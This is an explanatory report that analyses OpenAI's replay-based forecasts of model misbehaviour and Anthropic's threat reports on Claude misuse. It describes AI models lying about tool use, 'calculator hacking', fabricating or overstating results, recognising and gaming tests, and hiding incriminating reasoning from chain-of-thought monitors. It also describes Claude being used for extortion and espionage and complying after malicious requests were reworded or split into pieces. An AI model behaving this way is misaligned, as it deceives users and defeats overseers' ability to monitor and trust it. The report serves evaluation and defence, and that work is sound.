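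The gap partly reflects how little the challenging prompts could measure. Three of their six misses concerned extremism, where they could not show whether models had improved or worsened because every model had a perfect score. If extremism is excluded, the gap is much smaller, with the replay right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. Being unable to detect any change in extremism is still a serious fault in the challenging prompts.

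Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the only release for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results. Some of those forecasts came after the release. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered new figures on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes. Registering the figures first protects against fitting the forecasts to the outcomes, but OpenAI did not have the revised figures when it decided to release the model.

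### Forecasting how common it will be

The replay also predicts actual rates, which a set of difficult prompts cannot do directly. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The table gives six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, all per 100,000 replies. The last column shows the error from assuming that the rates would stay the same as GPT-5.2's.

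| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
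| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

Across all 20 categories, the replay did not beat the assumption of no change. Williams and colleagues had registered this comparison as their main test. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed result. If a behaviour occurs at rate q and the forecast was p, the penalty is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

For rare behaviours, the penalty for p minus the penalty for a rival forecast b is approximately

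q ln(b / p) − (b − p)

For calculator hacking, q is 35.2, p is 1.7 and b is 11.0, all per 100,000, so the replay does worse by about 35.2 × 1.87 − 9.3, or 56. By the same formula, it does worse by about 99 on fabricated facts and better by about 97 on lying about tools, which it forecast accurately. The other 17 categories nearly cancel out, so the replay does worse overall because of its bad forecasts for calculator hacking and fabricated facts.

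This score gives most weight to common behaviours. Extremism rose more than fivefold in GPT-5.4, but from such a low rate that it hardly affected the total. The replay did better where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of 11 categories. OpenAI emphasises this result because large changes matter most to a decision about release. But nobody knows in advance which categories will change that much, and selecting them afterwards puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage. The replay came closer in only three of the nine categories that changed less.

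For the typical category, rates also varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes OpenAI made to system prompts during that time may explain some of this variation. The researchers conclude that they should probably have replayed only the most recent conversations.

### The forecast that was wrong by a factor of 21

The replay predicted that the rate of calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the rate rose to 35.2. In 10 million replies, that is about 3,500 cases, compared with the 170 OpenAI would have expected.

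Chance cannot explain the difference. OpenAI sampled about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2's traffic. A rate of 1.7 per 100,000 amounts to about three cases in that sample, but the true rate would have produced about 70.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. If the simulation were perfect, this would give the same rate as production. Any remaining difference must come from the simulation's conditions, since the model and the conversations are the same. They could then measure separately how much it mattered that the original forecast used conversations with GPT-5.2. The two errors multiply:

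actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / rate in the replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations) × (rate in that replay / forecast)

The second factor, which reflects changes in users' requests, was at most about 2.5 in any category. For calculator hacking, the first factor, which reflects the simulated conditions, must therefore have been at least 8, so it accounted for most of the error.

The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with a different system from the one in ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since corrected. That explanation is plausible because calculator hacking depends on how the model uses its browser. The replay detected calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 but badly undercounted it in GPT-5.4, even though OpenAI by then knew exactly what to look for.

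OpenAI had already used an early version of these forecasts in deciding to release GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says they suggested that very significant increases in misaligned behaviour were unlikely. Calculator hacking and lying about tools then both roughly tripled. Together they still affected only about 0.24% of replies, so OpenAI might say neither increase was very significant. But a reader of the card would not have expected them.

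### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, separate copies of the model read complete transcripts and judged whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. Second, a monitor searched the chain of thought for explicit remarks about being in an alignment test. Third, they checked for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone would oversee or grade the model's work.

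| | Judged to be a test | Model remarks on being tested | Metagaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29% |

The detector labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real traffic. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer in a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mislabelled mostly came from users who were trying out ChatGPT themselves or wanted help with schoolwork.

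These figures show that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked, which is different from thinking about it unprompted. In the four tests of ability, the model never remarked that it was in an alignment test, though the detector recognised nearly all of them as tests. The 26.8% for scheming comes mostly from one test about sabotaging safety evaluations, where the rate was 44%. In eight of the other fourteen tests, the model made no such remarks.

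Metagaming is better evidence that awareness affects results. On a scale from 0 to 100, a monitor rated metagaming's average influence on the model's decisions at 50 in the scheming tests, 73 in the reward hacking tests and 0.08 in real traffic. An automated monitor's judgment of what influenced a decision is uncertain, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss. The ratings don't show whether metagaming made the model behave better or worse.

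Replayed conversations gave results close to real traffic on all three measures. The slightly lower rates in the replays may reveal a flaw in the simulation. A reply to Williams and colleagues' forum announcement explains that models tend to suspect a test, in real use as well as in simulation, when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly. The reply attributes the lower rate in replays to this tendency.

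The replay did better than the challenging prompts because OpenAI had selected those prompts for difficulty. Evaluation awareness does not explain the difference, since both sets of prompts came from real traffic. Replays do reduce evaluation awareness compared with artificial tests, including many of those that developers use for the most serious kinds of misalignment.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

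Replaying a chat is fairly simple because the model only has to write a reply. An AI agent, by contrast, may make hundreds of calls to tools that read files, run programs or contact other services. By the time of the replay, those files and services have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools for about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of some services. When the agent ran a command that needed only the code, the imitating model could run it on the copy and return the real result.

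To measure realism, they showed a GPT-5.4 model a real and a simulated version of the same session and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had no extra material, and 49.5% when the imitating model had all of it. If the two versions were indistinguishable, the figure would be 50%.

That result is impressive, but it only measures whether the sessions look real to one model, and a convincing file listing can still be wrong. The more useful check was to replay GPT-5.4's own sessions, which produced rates of misbehaviour that roughly matched the real ones. The original session also helps less when the new model takes a very different path, which may well happen when it misbehaves in a new way.

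OpenAI has continued to use the method. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### WildChat as a substitute for private data

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. To test whether outsiders could do something similar, the team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset that Clio's developers also used. Users contributed the conversations in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

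Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do worse in a category 64% of the time, versus 50% by chance. They are useful for telling rare failures from common ones, but weak for choosing between two similar models.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that WildChat also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the real one. An outside researcher with access to the model could therefore have found the fault using conversations at least 18 months old. The researcher would still have needed an audit that could recognise the fault, and might have had to do this without the chain of thought, which OpenAI does not publish. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the chain of thought from the grader,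 the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

WildChat's errors were about 37 times larger in six categories connected with agents and tools than in the rest. Calculator hacking is one of the six, so the good match for GPT-5.1 may have been partly luck. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. They are a poor guide to how a model behaves as an agent working for hours, or with someone who has confided in ChatGPT for months.

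Companies cannot share their users' data, but public conversations allow comparisons between their models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to look for any misalignment. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

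Ordinary chats may reveal a model's tendency towards rare and serious misbehaviour, which would be useful. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious explanation, that Petri's overall scores may depend heavily on common faults such as invented facts and poor judgment about when to refuse. They could not tell which explanation was right. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

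### Checking later forecasts, and what a replay misses

By July 2026 OpenAI was publishing such forecasts with its releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much prohibited content overall as GPT-5.5. It predicted that prohibited sexual content would rise by 40%, to 0.07% of replies, and that bad replies on mental health would fall by about 40%, to 0.02%. OpenAI treated a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large at most 10% of the time, and did not adjust for testing many categories. Testing ten categories this way would produce one significant result on average even if nothing had changed.

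The simulation had improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2. But OpenAI could not check the forecast it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the system too much. It therefore lost the method's main advantage over an ordinary safety test, which is that anyone can compare the forecast with the outcome.

Comparing a forecast with the rate measured after release also doesn't test the grader, because OpenAI uses the same automated grader for both. If the grader misses half of all cases both times, the two figures will still agree. For several kinds of dishonesty, the grader also depends on the model's chain of thought revealing what the model was doing. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better able to control what it wrote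 there.

The 20 categories do not include sycophancy. A replay might well have exposed the flattery in the April 2025 update, which appeared in everyday chats, but only if the audit had treated it as misbehaviour. The method also generates only one reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several. A single reply can show that a model encourages a delusion, but not what the user would have written next.

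Replaying real conversations still misses rare failures, for the same reason other tests do. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure failures that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the bias, but this would still miss failures that arise only from a new ability. People rarely ask an older model for work that only its successor can do, and criminals who find the older model useless have little reason to keep asking it for help.

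## Data extortion and espionage with Claude Code, 2025

By mid-2025, Claude could do useful work for criminals and spies. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described how their use of it had grown. In March 2025, people were copying text from a chatbot to build malware or deceptive emails. After Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, they used it to write their tools faster. In two campaigns that Anthropic disclosed later that year, they also used it to carry out break-ins.

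### The extortion of 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and then demanded money to keep it private. The criminal targeted at least 17 organizations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal usually demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin and gave victims two or three days to pay.

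Claude Code looked for vulnerable systems, worked inside the victims' networks and sorted the stolen records. It used the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote a ransom note for each victim. The criminal set the aims and gave Claude a standing file of preferred methods, along with a false explanation of the work. Claude made many of the choices within those instructions, including which data to take. Anthropic concluded that one person with such a tool could have the impact of a criminal team.

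The published evidence shows what kind of help Claude gave but not how much damage followed. Anthropic described the operation as "potentially affecting" the 17 organisations and did not say how many lost data or paid a ransom. The ransom note and extortion plan it published are simulations that its staff wrote after studying the real ones.

Anthropic did not explain what first drew its attention to the criminal, or how long the misuse had lasted by then. Its later report on the espionage case dates the discovery to June, whereas Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* puts the campaign in July. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), a summary of the August report, says the company banned the accounts as soon as it found the operation. If both dates are right, the criminal must have carried on after the ban with new accounts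 or other tools.

After the bans, Anthropic built a classifier for this kind of activity and added another detection method to its routine checks. It also gave technical details of the attacks to partners and authorities. It did not mention warning the victims, some of whom would have learned of the theft from ransom notes on their screens.

### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it made public on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that the company believes works for the Chinese state had tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

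People chose the targets and built the software that assigned tasks to many copies of Claude and tracked the results. Claude surveyed the targets' systems, found weaknesses, gained access, and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. A person had to approve the move from surveying to breaking in, the wider use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what to take. In a shorter announcement with the same title, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

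Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous abilities in the company's models, described the detection under oath to Congress in December. According to the transcript, House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), an automated system flagged the activity within two weeks of the group's first confirmed attack, and people began investigating immediately. When a congressman asked why it took so long, Graham answered that the group had put great effort into disguising its activity and that each piece of the work looked harmless by itself.

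The investigation lasted another ten days, and Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them. Some accounts may therefore have stayed active for up to 24 days after the first attack. That is a long time for such an operation. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness and get in, and in another it took two to six hours to extract and sort a database.

Anthropic notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, informed the authorities and shared what it had learned with other AI developers. It also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing a system to detect autonomous attacks early. The bans ended the group's use of those accounts but may not have ended the spying, since closing a Claude account does not remove an intruder from a company's network. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access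 to other teams for longer operations. The notices probably helped the organisations that the group had already entered more than the bans did.

### How an account investigation works

This investigation started with an automated flag. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for cyberattacks and fixed rules to search for known patterns. The classifiers can recognise a familiar kind of attack even when its wording doesn't match any pattern described in the rules.

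Outside tips are the other common source. The August report describes how North Koreans used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false identities. Anthropic found many of their accounts by following up on public reporting, and more through information that partners shared privately.

Investigators then review what the flagged account has done. This is difficult in cybersecurity because honest security staff also probe systems for weaknesses. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that any request to find weaknesses should raise an instant flag. A flag may be reasonable, but blocking all such requests would also stop the people who repair the weaknesses. Investigators have to consider the context, such as whose systems the user is probing and what happens to the results. For example, a security tester has little reason to sort a stranger's files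 by their value to a spy.

The next task is to find the other accounts in the same operation. The espionage group used many accounts, each for part of the work, and the pattern became clear only when someone compared them, as with the spam network that Anthropic found through Clio.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much linking them can help. Suppose a certain kind of request is only 1.2 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, n of them multiply the odds that the user is an attacker by

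1.2ⁿ

An attacker who sends 100 such requests from one account raises the odds by a factor of about 83 million. If the attacker spreads them over ten accounts, the ten requests from each raise its odds by a factor of only 6. Starting from odds of one in a million, a reviewer who looks at any one of these accounts would put the odds at about 6 in a million, while a reviewer who has linked all ten would put them at 83 to 1. Real requests are related to one another, so the true gain is smaller.

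Anthropic has not published how it linked the accounts, though it used Claude to analyse the very large amount of data involved. Investigators also have to decide when to act, because banning the first account stops some of the harm at once but may warn the operators before investigators find the rest.

Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham added that they took a Chinese lunch break.

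The working hours are weak evidence, because several other countries share China's time zone and a careful group could imitate the schedule. The overlap with known infrastructure is probably stronger, but Anthropic did not publish the details, and Klein said there was more he could not reveal. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China does not support hacking. Anthropic expressed high confidence in its conclusion, but outsiders cannot check it.

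Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a large American company's model when using it was likely to get them caught. She suggested to CyberScoop that they may have wanted the publicity to send a message to Washington. But Graham told Congress that the group used an American model because American models were the best available.

The last step is disclosure. Victims, authorities and other developers need the information quickly, but the public account can come later. In the espionage case, the public account came about two months after the activity was first flagged.

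### What the pre-release tests had measured

Anthropic did not say which models the criminal or the espionage group used. Its newest at the time were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August. Anthropic described the May models in their system card as particularly good at complex coding and able to do it on their own for long periods.

The cyber tests in that card were mostly set challenges, sorted by type, with some simulated networks. In a typical challenge, the model must break into a specially prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a security firm that helped test the models, reports in *From Scripts to Strategy* that Opus 4 solved 31 of 48 challenges and Sonnet 4 solved 25. On Cybench, another set of challenges, Opus 4 solved 22 of 39, according to The Stack.

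Anthropic did not conclude from these results that the models were harmless. Its *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4*, published in July 2025, reported that Opus 4 had become much better at finding weaknesses and carrying out multi-step attacks, but that the models had trouble keeping to a long plan when they met unexpected obstacles.

The espionage group worked around that limitation by using software to track the plan and having staff check Claude's work before the next stage began.

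Opus 4's score of 31 out of 48, or about 65%, can illustrate how much such help adds to what a model achieves alone. Suppose an operation has five stages and the model completes each with a probability of 0.65. If it gets one attempt at each stage, the chance that it completes all five is 0.65⁵, or about 12%. If a person can spot a failure and let the model try each stage up to three times, the chance of completing a stage rises to

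1 − 0.35³ ≈ 0.96

and the chance of completing all five rises to about 80%. This treats the attempts as independent, which is too generous, since some stages will defeat the model however often it tries. It also requires someone to recognise the failures, which mattered a great deal with a model that sometimes invented its successes.

Anthropic did less testing for Opus 4.1. Its safety policy required comprehensive new tests only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo them. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), Opus 4.1 did not meet that standard, so the company ran a smaller set of tests voluntarily. *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the result on Cybench, where Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 challenges and Opus 4 solved 16, a difference too small to show much about their relative ability. Opus 4 had solved 22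 of 39 in May. Removing four challenges would not explain a drop of six, so Anthropic may also have changed how it ran or scored the test.

Anthropic also tested whether the models would refuse harmful requests. Opus 4.1 gave a harmless reply to 98.76% of single messages that clearly broke Anthropic's rules, compared with 97.27% for Opus 4. Opus 4.1 refused only 0.08% of harmless messages on sensitive subjects. These are good results, but a step in an attack that looks like routine technical work resembles the harmless messages more than the harmful ones. A model that helps with such a step is doing what scores well on the second test, and neither test would show that the step was part of a larger operation.

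Some of the other tests did use longer exchanges. Anthropic had another model hold 1,160 simulated conversations with Opus 4.1, each with 24 to 64 turns, and found that Opus 4.1 cooperated with extreme misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4. These conversations mostly concerned blatant dangers, such as helping someone acquire nuclear weapons. Three further tests measured whether the model would carry out malicious coding tasks, and Opus 4.1 complied about as often as Opus 4. Anthropic's plan for that risk included monitoring after release and banning accounts, and Anthropic caught the espionage group through monitoring.

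More realistic tests would have helped Anthropic estimate what a skilled team could do with Claude Code, but would not have revealed whether such a team existed or when it would attack. A high score on a cyber test can also indicate both risk and benefit, because the same ability that helps attackers lets defenders find and repair weaknesses. Anthropic made this argument when explaining why it continues to release such models.

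### How much of the espionage Claude did

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, but was inconsistent about what the figure measured. It described the figure as a share of tactical operations in the full report and as a share of the whole campaign in the announcement. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that it was the share of tasks Claude had automated. Anthropic based the estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, and published no calculation.

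People's share of the work depends heavily on how it is measured. In the two stages with published times, a person spent 2 to 10 minutes on one and 5 to 20 minutes on the other while Claude worked for hours, so people accounted for 1% to 14% of the time. But they made the decisions that mattered most, including every choice of target.

None of this includes the work of building the software that ran the operation. Klein told CyberScoop that people built it and that this was the hardest part. Suppose the attacks would have taken people 1,000 hours, of which Claude did 850 hours' worth. If building the software took another 500 hours, Claude's share of the total falls from 85% to 57%. Its share rises as a group reuses the software, and would be 81% with ten times as many attacks.

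Klein and Graham also compared Claude's contribution with the work of about ten people. This is roughly the same estimate in another form. An operator who does 10% to 20% of a job and leaves the rest to the model can complete five to ten times as much work as before, which is the work of five to ten people.

The pace of the requests is good evidence that they were automated, but poor evidence that Claude was deciding which ones to make. Anthropic first announced that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. Even the lower rate is too fast for a person typing, but software following a fixed script could also reach it.

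Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its results and occasionally made them up. For example, it reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check all of its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Murray (2025) suggests in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that these errors may explain why the group succeeded against only a few of its roughly 30 targets. That is possible, but nobody knows how a human team would have done against the same organisations. A low success rate also matters less to an attacker when each attempt takes only minutes of a person's time.

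Other researchers doubted that the campaign was much of an advance. According to an Ars Technica article in the AI Incident Database, many compared AI with decades-old hacking toolkits, which are useful but did not make attacks much more severe. Graham conceded that Claude had used no fundamentally new techniques. The two sides differ mainly over how much the saved labour matters. If Anthropic's account is right, one operator could handle several targets at once, which matters even if every technique was old. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that this way of working had since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated.

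Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic", and the site counted at least four points in Anthropic's diagram where a person checked Claude's work. This fits the details in the full report but fits less well with the announcement, which called the campaign a large-scale attack "executed without substantial human intervention".

### The missing technical evidence

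Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces of a break-in such as the tools an attacker used or the addresses of the attacker's computers. Reports on a break-in usually include them. As Murray explains, other organisations can then search their own records for the same traces and learn whether they were victims too.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing tools could detect the methods it described. A consultant quoted by The Stack called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for coming forward but pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had stepped in or how reliable the results were. Finding out which tasks AI sped up would require a comparison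 with ordinary hacking tools, which Anthropic did not provide.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others that have agreements with it, but had not wanted to give them to the general public. This partly answers Beaumont's complaint, since some defenders did receive indicators they could act on. Organisations outside those agreements still could not check whether the group had attacked them. The public also had no way to test Anthropic's account, and the company has an interest in how capable its models appear.

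Congress still relied on that account. On 26 November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to testify, and Graham appeared in December. In its letter, the committee called the incident consequential for US homeland security. Eleven of the letter's twelve footnotes cite Anthropic's report, and the other cites a newspaper article about the campaign.

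## What later threat reports show about misuse

Both 2025 campaigns became public through threat intelligence reports, in which a developer describes people who misused its models and how it caught them. By late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had all published accounts of AI-assisted attacks, so outsiders could compare the companies' findings.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and the unauthorised copying of Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* calls the report the company's most detailed account of misuse so far.

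### Misuse that a test of the model could not reveal

In the fraud case, a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played most of the potential partners. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas, at least 25,000 people talking to them, and about 2.36 million messages. The studio advertised the apps as fully human and charged users to keep chatting. It also hired real people, about one for every three AI personas, to take video calls and make the apps seem genuine.

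Anthropic concluded that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange", because the studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app. A tester who tried the same instructions would have seen a model playing a character. The studio committed the fraud through what it told its customers and how it charged them. But testing could have revealed one failure, which was that Claude stayed in character after some users told the personas about serious illness or acute distress, even when it had recognised the harm in its reasoning.

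In another case, Anthropic suspects the attackers of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that developers had left there by mistake. During several break-ins, the attackers also stole API keys, which let a company's software use an AI model and bill that company for it. They used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

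A test can measure whether Claude will help with a break-in, but not whose account the request will come from. Stolen keys also make monitoring harder, because the account belongs to an honest customer and the attacker's requests may be mixed with that customer's normal traffic. An investigator who judges the account as a whole may well clear it.

In the surveillance case, one subscriber used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of Mali's mobile networks. Anthropic believes the subscriber was a consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service. Much of the work was the kind of software engineering that phone companies also need, but the subscriber also had Claude remove a warrant requirement from the part of the system that writes dossiers on phone numbers. The system runs on AI models installed in Mali, so Anthropic's ban on the account ended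 the engineering help but did not stop the surveillance.

The largest case by volume was unauthorized distillation. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model, and it is a normal method when that model's owner agrees. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to people affiliated with Alibaba, who made Claude write out its reasoning and used the results to train Alibaba's Qwen models. At the peak, they sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Asking a model to explain its reasoning is harmless by itself, so the purpose was apparent only from the number of requests and the links between accounts.

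Copying mainly hurts Anthropic's business, so the company has a strong interest in presenting it as a public danger. It argues that a copied model gains dangerous abilities without Claude's safeguards, even if the copied exchanges contain little about dangerous subjects. This argument is plausible but rests on research that Anthropic describes only briefly. Three US security agencies also accused Chinese companies of systematic copying the week Anthropic's report came out, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. China rejected the accusation. Google (2026) had reported in February that private companies around the world were trying to copy its models.

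Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 biology research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had possible military uses. In the six weapons cases, people in China, Russia and Yemen used Claude to write software for conventional weapons, or to gather information and buy goods for military customers.

Better tests could have caught some of the failures that Anthropic admits. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building tools to spy on other Iranians. Its safeguards were less effective when the user split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks and spread them over later sessions. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused to write a report for the security services. After the user reworded the request, Claude complied and named ten private citizens for the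 police to control. A developer could test for both task-splitting and rewording without knowing who would use them.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Their analysis comes closer than case studies can to showing what most attackers do with a model. But the sample was not random, because they included only the banned accounts with enough detail to classify.

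For each account, they summarised what the user had done and extracted the techniques involved. They then matched each technique to an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods hackers use. This gave 13,873 observations. The table shows how many accounts used Claude for some of the main activities.

| Activity | Share of the 832 accounts |
| --- | --- |
| Any method of avoiding detection | 84.4% |
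| Building tools for an attack, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from one computer to others inside a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks, and few used it to navigate a network they had already entered. About 80% used Claude Code.

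Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. Many risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one makes the total zero. Because the researchers added them, someone who had built working malware but had no known victim could still receive a high score. The score therefore ranks cases by how much attention they deserve and does not estimate the chance that an attack will succeed.

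The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The way they selected accounts could also produce a rise. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic bans 300 serious offenders and 700 minor ones in each half-year. If it has enough detail on 200 serious and 400 minor offenders in the first half, and on 280 and 220 in the second, the serious share rises from 33% to 56% even though the mix of offenders is the same. Without the total number of bans, nobody outside the company can rule this out.

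The study also treats each account as one attacker, although one person can run many. In the September report, a man in Bangladesh who produced fake news used 29 accounts, one after another.

The study's boldest claim is that orchestration now distinguishes the most dangerous attackers better than technical skill does. Orchestration means building software around a model so that it can carry out many stages of an attack without a person directing each one. The evidence about skill is fairly good. The correlation between an attacker's skill and the rest of the risk score was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

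The evidence about orchestration is much weaker. ATT&CK has no entry for it, so the researchers could not measure it across the 832 accounts or compare it with skill. They rely largely on the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, which had the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. That case may suggest a pattern, but it isn't enough to establish one. The score also rises with the model's contribution, so an attacker who has Claude carry out most of an attack will score highly almost by definition.

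### New abilities or more speed

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft mostly describe attackers using AI to do familiar things faster. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) gives examples of a hacker and a scam network that tried to make their existing work more efficient rather than build new methods around AI. OpenAI's next report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), mostly covers scams and covert influence campaigns. The announcement, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), adds that attackers typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages.

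Google's reports changed more over the year. In February, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reported that AI made attackers more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. In May, the group still found that attackers, like other users, most often used AI for research and troubleshooting. By September, according to CyberInsider, it had reported on a criminal who used several AI agents to build and launch a large password-theft operation in under six hours. In November, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) described a system that attacked known software flaws with no human input. Fixes for those flaws already existed, so the system made attacks faster but did not find new weaknesses.

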